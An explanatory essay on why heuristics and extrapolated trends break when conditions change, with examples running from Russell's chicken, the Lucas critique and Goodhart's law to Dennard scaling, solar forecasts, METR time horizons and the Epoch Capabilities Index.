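# Why heuristics fail when conditions change, and what surprises in AI progress show about extrapolating trends

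## What are a heuristic, a trend and a regime?

People and animals predict the future largely by expecting the past to repeat itself. Philosophers call this induction. Bertrand Russell gives a well-known example of how it fails in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). A man feeds a chicken every day, so the chicken's evidence that he will feed it again keeps growing until the day he wrings its neck. Nassim Taleb later retold the story with a turkey.

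In *On Induction*, the chapter with the chicken, Russell argued that repetition makes an expectation more and more probable but never certain, and that a probability always depends on the data behind it. Someone who has seen many white swans may reasonably expect the next one to be white. If they then learn that colour varies widely within many animal species, they should become less confident, even though they have seen the same number of white swans. Similarly, the chicken did not know why the man kept chickens. A bird that had seen what happened to last year's flock would have made a different forecast from the same record of feedings.

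### Definitions

A heuristic is a simple rule for judging or predicting that ignores most of the available information, such as the chicken's rule that the man brings food. Because it ignores so much, a heuristic takes little effort to use. A good one is right so often that its users may stop checking it, which is the worry behind Scott Alexander's essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*.

Extrapolating from numbers is similar. A forecaster fits a pattern to the values observed so far and continues it outside their range. If a child is 110 centimetres tall at five and 140 at ten, a straight line through those two points predicts the child's height at eleven well, but wrongly predicts a height of 2.6 metres at thirty.

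The prediction fails at thirty because children stop growing when they become adults. Bone growth is the driver of this trend, meaning the cause that produces it. In AI, the usual candidates for drivers are computing power, money and research effort. Childhood is the regime, which is the period, or more generally the range, in which the causes behind a pattern and the relations between them stay the same. A line fitted to data from one regime contains no information about where that regime ends.

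Knowing the causes behind a pattern can help a person foresee its exceptions. Russell's example was the rule that unsupported bodies fall, to which balloons and aeroplanes are exceptions. The laws of motion and gravitation explain both why a stone falls and why a balloon rises, so a person who knew them could have predicted that balloons would rise. As Russell saw, the laws raise the same problem as the rule, because our only reason to expect them to hold tomorrow is that they have held so far. But they have held in far more cases, and more varied ones, than any single pattern they explain.

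### Doubling times and logarithmic scales

Most of the AI trends that people argue about are exponential, meaning that a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. If the quantity has a doubling time of d months, meaning it doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months.

Small differences in the doubling time d produce large differences in growth within a few years. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, in one year, while one that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 2^3, or 8. After two years the factors are 10.8 and 64, and after three they are 35 and 512.

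On an ordinary chart, both curves stay near the bottom and then rise steeply. A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as long as the step from 500 to 1,000. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on this scale because the logarithm of a starting value x multiplied by 2^(t/d) is log x + t × (log 2)/d, which changes by the same amount with each unit of t. The slope is (log 2)/d, so a shorter doubling time d gives a steeper line. However, a point that sits slightly above the line may be off by a factor of two.

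### Four things people mean by "the trend broke"

The table holds invented numbers for a quantity that doubles every year, and for what may become of it after the fourth year.

| | Year 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Level jump | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 48 | 96 | 192 | 384 |
| Slope change | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 72 | 216 | 648 |
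| Levelling-off | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 6.8 | 11.6 | 18.0 | 24.9 | 30.7 |
| Failed measure: the measure | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Failed measure: the real thing | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |

In a level jump, the quantity is multiplied once by an extra factor, here three, and then doubles every year as before. On a logarithmic chart, the new line runs parallel to the old one and stays about 1.6 years ahead of it. In a slope change, the growth rate changes, here from doubling to tripling, and the distance from the old line grows without limit. Statisticians call both structural breaks, which are points where the parameters of a statistical relation change. The two are hard to tell apart at first. The level jump looks larger in year 5, at 48 against 24, and the slope change doesn't overtake it until year 7.

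A trend can level off without any break in that sense. The numbers in the table come from a single S-curve, which starts almost exponentially and flattens towards a ceiling, here 40. The curve itself did not change after year 4. The mistake was fitting an exponential to its early part. The early values also give little information about where the ceiling is. The fourth value would be 7.9 with a ceiling of 400 and 8.0 with a ceiling of 4,000, and few real measurements are precise enough to distinguish the two. The yearly gains are misleading too, because they keep rising until the curve passes its inflection point, at half the ceiling, between years 6 and 7. The growth factor gives better warning, because by then it has fallen from about 2 to about 1.4.

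In the last two rows, the measure keeps doubling while the thing it stood for has nearly stopped growing, as can happen when a school drills its pupils for one particular exam. A plot of the measure alone would show a perfect trend. The reverse is also very common in AI. A test has a top mark, so once models approach it their scores flatten even if the models keep improving. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, says a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) usually lasts one to three years before it saturates in this way. A flattening score is therefore poor evidence of flattening ability until someone has checked how much higher the scores could have gone.

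### METR's time horizon

Two measures of AI ability are meant to stay useful for longer than most benchmarks do. One is the time horizon, developed by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

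METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR has over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all self-contained and with results that a computer can score. It pays professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one hour and four hours average to two. For the tasks without reliable timings it relies on expert estimates or on times from quality checks. The AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve for the chance of success against the human time. In outline the curve is

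p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon: when t equals h, the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon is always shorter. If b is 1, it is a quarter of h.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the AI works. Agents usually finish their successful tasks several times faster than people do. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so the AI does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The person in the comparison is new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, and needs longer than a colleague who already knows the code.

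METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and said the trend might have accelerated since 2024. The post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* put the faster doubling time at four months. It projected that AI agents would manage a month of human work (167 hours) by the end of 2027 at that rate, or by the end of 2029 at the seven-month rate. The post advised against extending either line much further, because automated AI research could steepen it and limits on computing power could flatten it around 2030.

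In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy Lee (2026) listed time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's confidence interval for the last figure runs from 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence of its upper limit. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In addition, only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the larger suite that METR (2026) introduced as Time Horizon 1.1 have measured human times.

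Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR published a new round of evaluations in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. This round adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

The scale also has a subtler problem that adding more long tasks won't fix. A straight line on METR's chart treats every tenfold increase in task length as an equal step. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming this, and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 and o1 are near the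 two ends of the 2-to-30-minute range, so part of the rise between them may be due to the scale rather than to improvement in the models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's mid-2026 description, into a single score for each model. Hardly any two models have been run on the same set of benchmarks, because old models score zero on the hard ones and nobody runs new models on the easy ones. The index therefore relies on overlap between models. If models A and B have both been run on one benchmark, and B and C on another, then A and C can be compared through B.

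Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave the statistical model behind it:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit more capable is expected to score 73%. Ho and colleagues fitted C, D and α together to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They did not use release dates or computing power in the fit, so the steady rise they found in the best models' capability, about 0.55 units a year, was not built into the method.

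The formula doesn't determine the zero point or the size of a unit, so Ho and colleagues set both by convention, using an old benchmark called WinoGrande. The published ECI rescales the result to more readable numbers. Because the zero point is arbitrary, differences between ECI scores are meaningful but ratios aren't. A score of 160 doesn't mean that a model is twice as capable as one that scores 80, and an ECI score has no doubling time. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale tracks the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly closely (R² = 0.85), so a straight line on an ordinary ECI chart corresponds to a straight line on METR's logarithmic one. A gain of 0.55 units in a year on their original scale corresponds to a horizon about 7.6 times as long, or a doubling roughly every four months.

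On November 11, 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the latest record in *The Epoch Brief*, 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which is more than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. Reasoning models are language models trained to work through intermediate steps before they answer, and the first widely known one was OpenAI's o1-preview of September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since matched Fable's record, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195*.

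Measuring ability with a single number treats it as a single thing, which Ho and colleagues concede it is not, and can hide differences between skills. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* showed that the earlier GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

Ho and colleagues also extended their trend line by three years. It reaches about 4.4 units on their scale by October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. They called the forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend.

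### Two opposite errors

When a new observation looks odd against a long record, a forecaster can mistakenly keep trusting a pattern whose regime has ended, as the chicken did, or announce the end of a pattern that in fact continues. If the chicken had fled for good the first time its breakfast came late, it would have missed breakfast on every remaining day but the last.

The post *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast made in early 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 held the record with a time horizon of about five hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, while a doubling time of four months implied about 48. The forecaster suspected that progress had sped up and guessed 24. Two and a half months later, Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, compared with the 6.4 hours implied by the old trend and the 7.7 implied by the four-month doubling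 time.

Both predictions lie inside METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours, so although this looks like a break, the measurement could not rule out either rate. Tests for structural breaks need more than one data point after the suspected change, and a forecaster who waits for those points risks the chicken's error of relying on a pattern that has already ended.

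## Why does a rule that worked for years stop working?

A forecaster who knows what a rule depends on can watch for changes in that condition instead of waiting for the rule to fail several times. The chicken's rule worked only as long as the man wanted the bird alive. Investors, lenders and central banks have relied on rules whose conditions were about as easy to overlook.

### Fit to an environment

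Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, compared rational behaviour to scissors, with a person's limited capacity to compute as one blade and the structure of the environment as the other. Scissors need both blades to cut, and likewise nobody can judge a heuristic without knowing where people will use it.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer calls this match between heuristics and environments ecological rationality. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) gives the example of a baseball fielder running to catch a ball that is already high in the air. The fielder can ignore spin, wind and distance, and only has to watch the ball and adjust running speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. This rule fails if the ball has only just left the bat. The fielder then has to run so that the ball appears to rise at a constant rate.

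People usually defend simple rules on the ground that they save effort. Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that simple rules can also be more accurate, even when information costs nothing. They start from a standard result in statistics:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Suppose someone fits the same kind of curve to many different samples from one source. Bias is the gap between the average of those curves and the truth, variance is how widely the curves scatter around that average, and noise is the part of the data that no method can predict. A flexible method has low bias because its curves can take almost any shape, but it has high variance because they also follow the random variation in each sample.

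Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted polynomials to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in the year 2000. A polynomial's curve can bend more often as its degree rises, so each increase in degree brought the curve closer to the 30 observations. But a polynomial of degree 4 best predicted temperatures outside the sample, and higher degrees did worse.

This effect isn't limited to weather. Experienced retail managers often count a customer as lost after nine months without a purchase, and this rule predicted better than a complex statistical model. It would presumably do badly for a mattress shop, where customers usually go years between purchases. Across 20 datasets, tallying, which counts the reasons for each option without weighting them, predicted better on average than multiple regression, which estimates the best weights. Earlier work had found that tallying does well when the outcome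 is hard to predict, the reasons overlap, and there are at most about ten cases for each reason. So a simple rule can lose its advantage even if the world hasn't changed, because its users have collected enough data for a more complicated rule to predict better.

*Homo heuristicus Outnumbered* (2011) disputes the evidence that most people think with such heuristics. Whether people use them is a separate question from how well the heuristics predict.

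### Equal weights against optimised portfolios

Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for working out how to choose the portfolio with the highest expected return for a given risk. His method needs estimates of every asset's average return and volatility, and of how the assets move together. When he invested his own retirement savings, he instead split the money equally. This heuristic is called 1/N because each of N assets gets the same share.

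In *1/N*, a draft of the study they later published as *Optimal versus naive diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006) compared equal weights with 14 optimising models on seven sets of monthly returns. For each month, they typically estimated a model's inputs from the previous ten years of data and used the model to choose a portfolio. They scored the results by the Sharpe ratio (the return above that of a safe asset, divided by volatility), the certain return an investor would accept in place of the risky one, and the amount of trading.

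None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal weights. Even the one with the best Sharpe ratios did not beat equal weights by a statistically significant margin in any of the seven datasets. The main problem was that optimisation greatly magnifies errors in the estimated returns. DeMiguel and colleagues give an example with two assets that each return 8% a year on average, have a volatility of 20%, and have a correlation of 0.99 with each other. The best portfolio holds half of each. If an investor mistakenly estimates the first asset's return at 9%, Markowitz's formula gives a weight of 635% to that asset and −535% to the other, so the investor would have to borrow and sell the second asset to buy more of the first.

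In simulations, the optimising models beat equal weights when they had a long history to learn from, when the true best portfolio was much better than equal weights, and when there were few assets. With figures typical of US shares, the basic Markowitz model needed more than 3,000 months of data (about 250 years) for 25 assets and more than 6,000 months (about 500 years) for 50. That much data would help only if the market had stayed in one regime throughout. An investor who uses a longer history reduces the variance of the estimates but also includes more data from conditions that no longer hold.

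Collins followed up the replies in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* and found that researchers still disagree about how far the result extends. Kritzman, Page and Turkington objected to using recent average returns as forecasts. In February 2009, returns over the previous five years averaged −5.66% for large US shares and about 3% for bonds, and nobody who expected those returns to continue would hold the shares. The three found that optimised portfolios did better than equally weighted ones with longer samples, or even with invented but plausible expected returns.

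Hsu and colleagues, also in Collins's survey, attributed most such victories to data snooping, where researchers try many variations and publish the ones that worked. Li worried about a related bias: results from a handful of datasets may depend on which ones the researcher picked. Li designed a test that judges each strategy by its overall performance across many datasets, and applied it to 13 optimising rules that earlier papers had reported as better than 1/N. Collins concluded that he should stop citing the 500-year figure as an established fact, though he thought nobody had clearly shown optimisation to be better.

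Even 1/N needs some judgement about its environment, because the investor has to decide what counts as an asset. Given two bonds and three shares, an investor who counts five assets puts 60% into shares, while one who counts two kinds of asset puts 50% into them.

### A condition that never varied

A rule can also depend on something that stayed the same throughout the data. Suppose that the default rate on mortgages follows

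default rate = a + b × (borrower risk) + c × (house-price growth)

and that house prices grew by the same amount g in every year on record. The data then determine b and the sum a + c × g, but give no way to separate a from c. The model will fit the past and predict well for as long as growth stays at g, and nothing in its performance will indicate how much it relies on that.

US lenders before 2007 were in a milder version of this position. House-price growth had varied, and prices had fallen in some regions, such as Texas in the 1980s, but the lenders' models were based on decades without a national fall. Suppose a family buys a house for $200,000 with a loan of $190,000, and then loses its income. If the price has risen by even 5%, the family can sell the house for $210,000 and repay the loan. If the price has fallen by 10%, the house sells for $180,000, which leaves the family $10,000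 short, and it may well default. In a model fitted to years of rising prices, job losses would have seemed to add almost no risk of default.

*Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Lehnert, Gerardi and colleagues, 2008) tested whether careless lending could instead explain the wave of defaults on subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. It found that the mix of loans had become riskier, but by far too little to explain the increase. The average loan made in 2006 defaulted more often than the riskiest category of loans made in 2004. House-price growth collapsed from the spring of 2006, so later borrowers had much less time to gain equity from rising prices. The 2006 loans may have been worse in ways that lenders' records did not show, but the comparison makes a change in recorded borrower risk an unlikely main cause.

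Lehnert and colleagues reasoned that anyone who invested heavily in subprime loans in 2005 and 2006 must have expected either that house prices would hold up or that a fall would not raise defaults much. In *Reasonable People Did Disagree*, Gerardi, Foote and Willen reviewed what economists wrote during the boom and found that the profession had offered little to counter the optimistic forecasts, though critics have since said that basic economic evidence pointed to a crash.

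### People adapt to the rule

Some rules fail because people act on them, whereas lenders' belief that house prices would rise forever did not cause the fall, at least not directly. The best-known example of a rule that failed because people acted on it is the Phillips curve. A. W. Phillips found in British data for 1861 to 1957 that wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Economists later built this into large models as a trade-off, in which a government could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation.

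In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, showed how such a trade-off could be real in the data and still be useless to a government. In his model, sellers see the price in their own market but not the general price level. If only their own price has risen, it pays to produce more. If all prices have risen equally, they gain nothing by it. Sellers therefore have to guess how much of an unexpected price rise is local. With σ² for the variance of the general price level around what people expected, and τ² for the variance of local prices around the general level, the best guess is that a fraction

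θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

of the surprise is local. If β measures how strongly sellers respond to a local price rise, then total output y, averaged over all markets, is

y = y* + θβ × (p − p̄)

where y* is normal output, p is the general price level and p̄ is the level people expected (all in logarithms, so that small differences are roughly percentages). If prices usually rise by π a year and everyone knows this, p̄ is last year's price level plus π. The equation becomes

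y = y* + θβ × (inflation − π)

In an invented example, θβ is 0.5 and expected inflation π is 2%. Output is then 1% above normal in a year with 4% inflation, and 1% below normal in a year with no inflation. An economist who plots these years finds that output differs from normal by 0.5 × inflation − 1, and concludes that steady inflation of 6% would keep output 2% above normal. If the government tries this, output returns to normal once people expect 6% inflation, because the constant in the equation changes from −1 to −3.

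The slope can also change. If the new policy makes the price level harder to predict, σ² rises and sellers treat less of each surprise as local. For example, if σ² rises from τ² to 3τ², θ falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and a surprise of a given size has half its former effect on output.

Lucas accepted that the big economic models forecast well over a few quarters. He attributed this partly to forecasters' habit of adjusting the constants whenever recent predictions had missed in the same direction. The forecasters also made little use of data from before 1947, although more observations should have helped if the relations were fixed. He argued that accurate short-term forecasts give no evidence about what will happen under a new policy.

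The errors can be large. Hall and Jorgenson estimated how much a tax credit would raise business investment, assuming that firms regarded any tax change as permanent. But firms that expect a credit to end soon will hurry to buy equipment before it does. For a credit that lasts one year and is then absent for five, on average, Lucas calculated an effect about 4.5 times as large as the assumption of permanence implies, though he thought a more realistic treatment of delays would reduce this somewhat.

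The historical evidence for Lucas's argument is mixed. Alogoskoufis and Smith, in *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, examined British data from 1857 to 1987 and American data from 1892 to 1987, and found large shifts in the wage equations when the behaviour of inflation changed. The two main shifts coincided with the end of the classical gold standard in 1914 and the break-up of the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates in the late 1960s. But Blanchard, in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, found that the US central bank's sharp turn against inflation in October 1979 had little direct effect on the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, although the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates did shift. Lucas had written that people learn only gradually about a change that nobody has explained to them, so a delay of a few years doesn't refute him,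 but it does mean that his theory predicts the direction of a break better than its date.

Charles Goodhart, who advised the Bank of England, had made a similar observation in 1975. He told a conference in Sydney that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when the authorities start using it to steer the economy. He meant it as a joke, but economists now call it Goodhart's law. Central banks had begun to set targets for measures of the money supply because those measures had moved predictably with the rest of the economy, but the relationships then weakened. The oil shock and the property crash of 1973–74 would explain some of this, but Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's Law* (2018) that the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures that central banks had chosen as targets.

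The pattern Goodhart noticed is suggestive because all the measures went through the same oil shock. But chance could also explain it. If central banks picked the measures with the closest past fit, some of that fit was probably luck, and those measures would have fit less well later even without any pressure.

Goodhart's law also covers cases where nobody changes their expectations. In a teaching example from Lancaster University, a government notices that wedding ring sales correlate with population growth, and restricts ring sales to slow that growth. Couples marry without rings and have children anyway. Ring sales predicted births only as long as they reflected the number of marriages.

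### The driver runs out or is replaced

A trend over time usually depends on both how strongly a quantity responds to its driver and how fast the driver grows. Suppose each doubling of some ability takes three times as much money. If spending grows by 50% a year, ability grows by about 29% a year. If spending growth drops to 10%, ability growth drops to about 6%, even though the relation between money and ability has not changed.

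In this example, the slowdown has to come eventually. Ten doublings multiply the cost by 3^10, or about 59,000, so a project that began at $1 million now costs $59 billion, and two more doublings would bring the cost to over $500 billion. A forecaster who plotted ability against time on a logarithmic chart would see a straight line until the money ran short, but could have seen the problem years earlier by plotting ability against spending.

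That forecaster could still be wrong about the trend, because people look for new drivers when an old one stops working. Chip designers did this when Dennard scaling ended and smaller transistors no longer used proportionately less power. Revised scaling laws likewise led developers of language models to devote more of their computing power to training data. If several drivers have sustained a long trend in turn, that is some evidence that people will find another, but little evidence of how long the present one will last.

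### Goodman's "grue"

All these rules fitted the data well until they failed. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that we can't tell such rules from ones that will last by examining the record alone, however closely we look.

His argument uses an invented colour word. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date, say the start of 2050, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green and, because the examination took place before 2050, also grue. The same stones therefore support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two rules disagree only about emeralds that nobody examines before 2050, which would be green under the first rule and blue under the second. Examining another million green emeralds before then would still support both rules equally.

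The argument works for numbers too. A quantity that goes 1, 2, 4, 8 in its first four years fits the formula 2^(t−1), where t is the year. It fits this one just as exactly:

2^(t−1) + c × (t−1)(t−2)(t−3)(t−4)

The added term is zero in each of the first four years, whatever the value of c. In the fifth year it is 24c, so the forecast is 16 if c is 0, 40 if c is 1, and 4 if c is −0.5. The four data points give no reason to choose among these forecasts.

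Most people first reply that "grue" is a trick because its definition mentions a date. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006), a set of lecture notes, lists this as one possible fault of "grue", along with the ways it can be defined and its being an unnatural property. Goodman answered that the definition needs a date only because we start from "green" and "blue". Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2050 and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before 2050 and bleen otherwise, so "green" would seem like a trick to them for the same reason.

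When the data are numbers, a better reply is to prefer the simpler formula. The formula with c = 0 is shorter, and unnecessary terms add variance, as the London temperatures showed. But the simplest rule that fits the data isn't always true. Early data from an S-curve also fit an exponential, which is simpler.

Goodman's own solution was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", meaning that people have used it in far more predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) calls predicates "projectible" if we may carry them over from observed cases to new ones, and on Goodman's view entrenchment decides which predicates those are. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* rejects this solution as inadequate. Entrenchment does describe how people choose between such words, but it seems weak as a justification, because it too relies on a record of the past, and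 it is unclear why the way people have talked should be a guide to the colour of stones.

The philosopher Frank Jackson argued in 1975 that the problem is the sample, not the word "grue". The emeralds we have seen are grue only because someone examined them before 2050. Had they stayed in the ground past then, they would still have been green, and so not grue. We shouldn't assume that unobserved cases share a property if the observed cases have it only because of something the unobserved ones lack. The same test applies to mortgages. Borrowers in the old records repaid partly because house prices were rising, and borrowers in 2007 did not have that help.

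To apply Jackson's test, a forecaster has to know what would have happened under other conditions, and knowing the mechanism helps them work that out. Emeralds are green because traces of chromium or vanadium in the crystal absorb some colours of light, regardless of when the stone is dug up. A sceptic can invent grue-like rivals to the laws of chemistry too, but those laws have held in far more varied conditions than any rule about emeralds. Russell made the same point about the laws of motion.

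A forecaster who understands a mechanism must still predict the condition it depends on. In 2005 the investment bank Lehman Brothers made conditional forecasts for mortgages, stating what would follow if house prices took a given path. *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) reports these forecasts, and Bryan Caplan highlights them in his blog post *Conditional Insight, Unconditional Disaster*. In Caplan's summary, the key facts of the crisis follow from a simple model in which people inside and outside the industry greatly overestimated how much house prices would rise. After decades without a national fall in prices, lenders could understand what one would do to their loans and still think it unlikely.

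## Which technology trends broke, and which outlived forecasts of their end?

Like the mortgage lenders, chip makers relied on a rule that worked only under one condition. They could predict a transistor's speed and heat from its size as long as they kept lowering the voltage, but in the mid-2000s they found that they couldn't keep lowering it.

### Dennard scaling and Moore's law

Moore's law is the prediction by Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. By itself, it does not imply that chips will get faster. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out why smaller transistors could also run faster without making the chip hotter.

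A transistor is a switch that charges and discharges a small capacitance as it works. The power this takes is roughly

power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor of k and lower the voltage by the same factor. Capacitance also falls by a factor of k, and the frequency can rise by a factor of k because a smaller switch flips faster. Power is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency, so each transistor uses (1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k² of its former power. Its area also shrinks to 1/k² of what it was, so the heat from each square centimetre of chip stays the same. With k at about 1.4, a typical step between chip generations, the same area holds twice as many transistors, each 40% faster, and uses no more power.

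The supply voltage was the weak point. A transistor turns on at a certain threshold voltage and becomes slow if the supply voltage is too close to it, so engineers who lower the supply voltage must also lower the threshold. But a transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and this leakage grows about tenfold for every 0.1 volts taken off the threshold, so going from 0.4 to 0.2 volts multiplies it by about 100. This rate depends on temperature, and making the transistor smaller doesn't reduce it. By the mid-2000s leakage was wasting so much power that manufacturers stopped lowering the supply voltage at around one volt.

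At a fixed voltage, the same shrinkage leaves each transistor's power use unchanged, since (1/k) × 1 × k = 1. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, so the heat per square centimetre doubles with every generation. Manufacturers avoided this mainly by no longer raising the frequency.

Intel's 386 processor ran at 16 megahertz in 1985, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. That is a doubling every 2.4 years, although part of the gain came from designs that split each instruction into shorter steps. At the same rate, processors would have reached about 380 gigahertz by 2020, but Apple's M1, released that year, ran at 3.2 gigahertz. Transistor counts kept growing, from 125 million in the Pentium 4 to 16 billion in the M1, a doubling every 2.3 years. Designers used many of the extra transistors for additional processor cores, which speed up only programs that can divide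 their work.

Dennard and his colleagues pointed out in 1974 that a transistor's leakage behaviour does not scale with its size. Engineers therefore knew about the problem for thirty years before it stopped them, but they found it much harder to predict when that would happen. Intel, for example, had hoped to take the Pentium 4's design to about 10 gigahertz.

### Airspeed records

Moore's law continued because designers found another use for small transistors. A trend can also continue because a new technology takes over when the old one reaches its limit, as happened with the aircraft speed record.

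A propeller plane set a record of 469 miles per hour in 1939. Propellers lose efficiency when the tips of their blades approach the speed of sound, so this was close to their limit. Jets then raised the record to 606 mph in 1945, 822 in August 1955, 1,132 in March 1956 and 2,070 in 1965. Anyone who had used the physics of propellers to predict a plateau in airspeed would have been wrong, because jets didn't share that limit.

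The plateau came later, after Lockheed's SR-71 reached 2,193 mph in 1976. Nobody has broken that record since. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the history as three or four generations of technology, each improving until it reached its limits, and attributes the plateau to a lack of economic and regulatory will as well as to engineering. Will seems to have mattered, because the X-15 rocket plane had already flown at more than twice the SR-71's speed in 1967. The X-15 doesn't count for this record because a bomber carried it into the air.

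The research group AI Impacts calculated in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) that the air speed record rose by 16 mph a year before the 1956 flight of the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, and by 129 mph a year afterwards. The faster rate matches the rise from 822 mph in 1955 to 2,070 mph in 1965, so it lasted only about a decade. If it had continued, the record would now be almost 10,000 mph.

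### Solar power

Forecasters have also predicted the end of trends that then continued. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes scenarios for each energy source in its yearly *World Energy Outlook*. In early 2016, it projected that the world would add just 50 gigawatts of solar capacity a year and that growth would level out from 2017, according to ScienceAlert. Its 2018 baseline scenario had additions declining to 90 gigawatts a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The industry association SolarPower Europe counted 664 gigawatts added in 2025, about 13 times the first figure and 7 times the second, in *Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025* (2026).

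Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted the agency's successive projections against what happened. His chart became famous because the same error keeps recurring. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how each new outlook raised the starting point to match the latest data and then kept annual additions roughly constant.

The agency's short-range forecasts were better but still low. In 2021 it expected 162 gigawatts to be installed in 2022, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* (2021). The growth rates in pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026) imply that the world installed about 244 gigawatts that year. The two organisations may count capacity slightly differently, but that would hardly explain a gap of a third.

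In the agency's defence, its baseline scenarios describe what would follow from announced policies, and governments kept announcing more. Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated* points out that Greenpeace's scenarios were also too low, so hostility to solar power probably doesn't explain the low forecasts.

Simply continuing the exponential did badly in the other direction. In an appendix to *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), the economists Doyne Farmer and François Lafond noted that solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year for three decades and supplied 0.22% of the world's energy, while total energy use grew by 2.6% a year. They asked when solar would reach 20%, which means solving

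0.0022 × 1.425^t = 0.2 × 1.026^t

The formula gives 13.7 years, or about 2027, for the full target and a share of roughly 8% of all energy in 2025. According to PVTIME's *612GW! SolarPower Europe forecasts new global PV additions for 2026* (2026), solar supplied around 9% of the world's electricity in 2025. Since electricity generation uses about 40% of all energy, that is a little under 4% of the total, less than half of what the trend implied. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production follows an exponential trend less closely than costs do, and that the same exercise in 1980 would have been far too optimistic about nuclear power.

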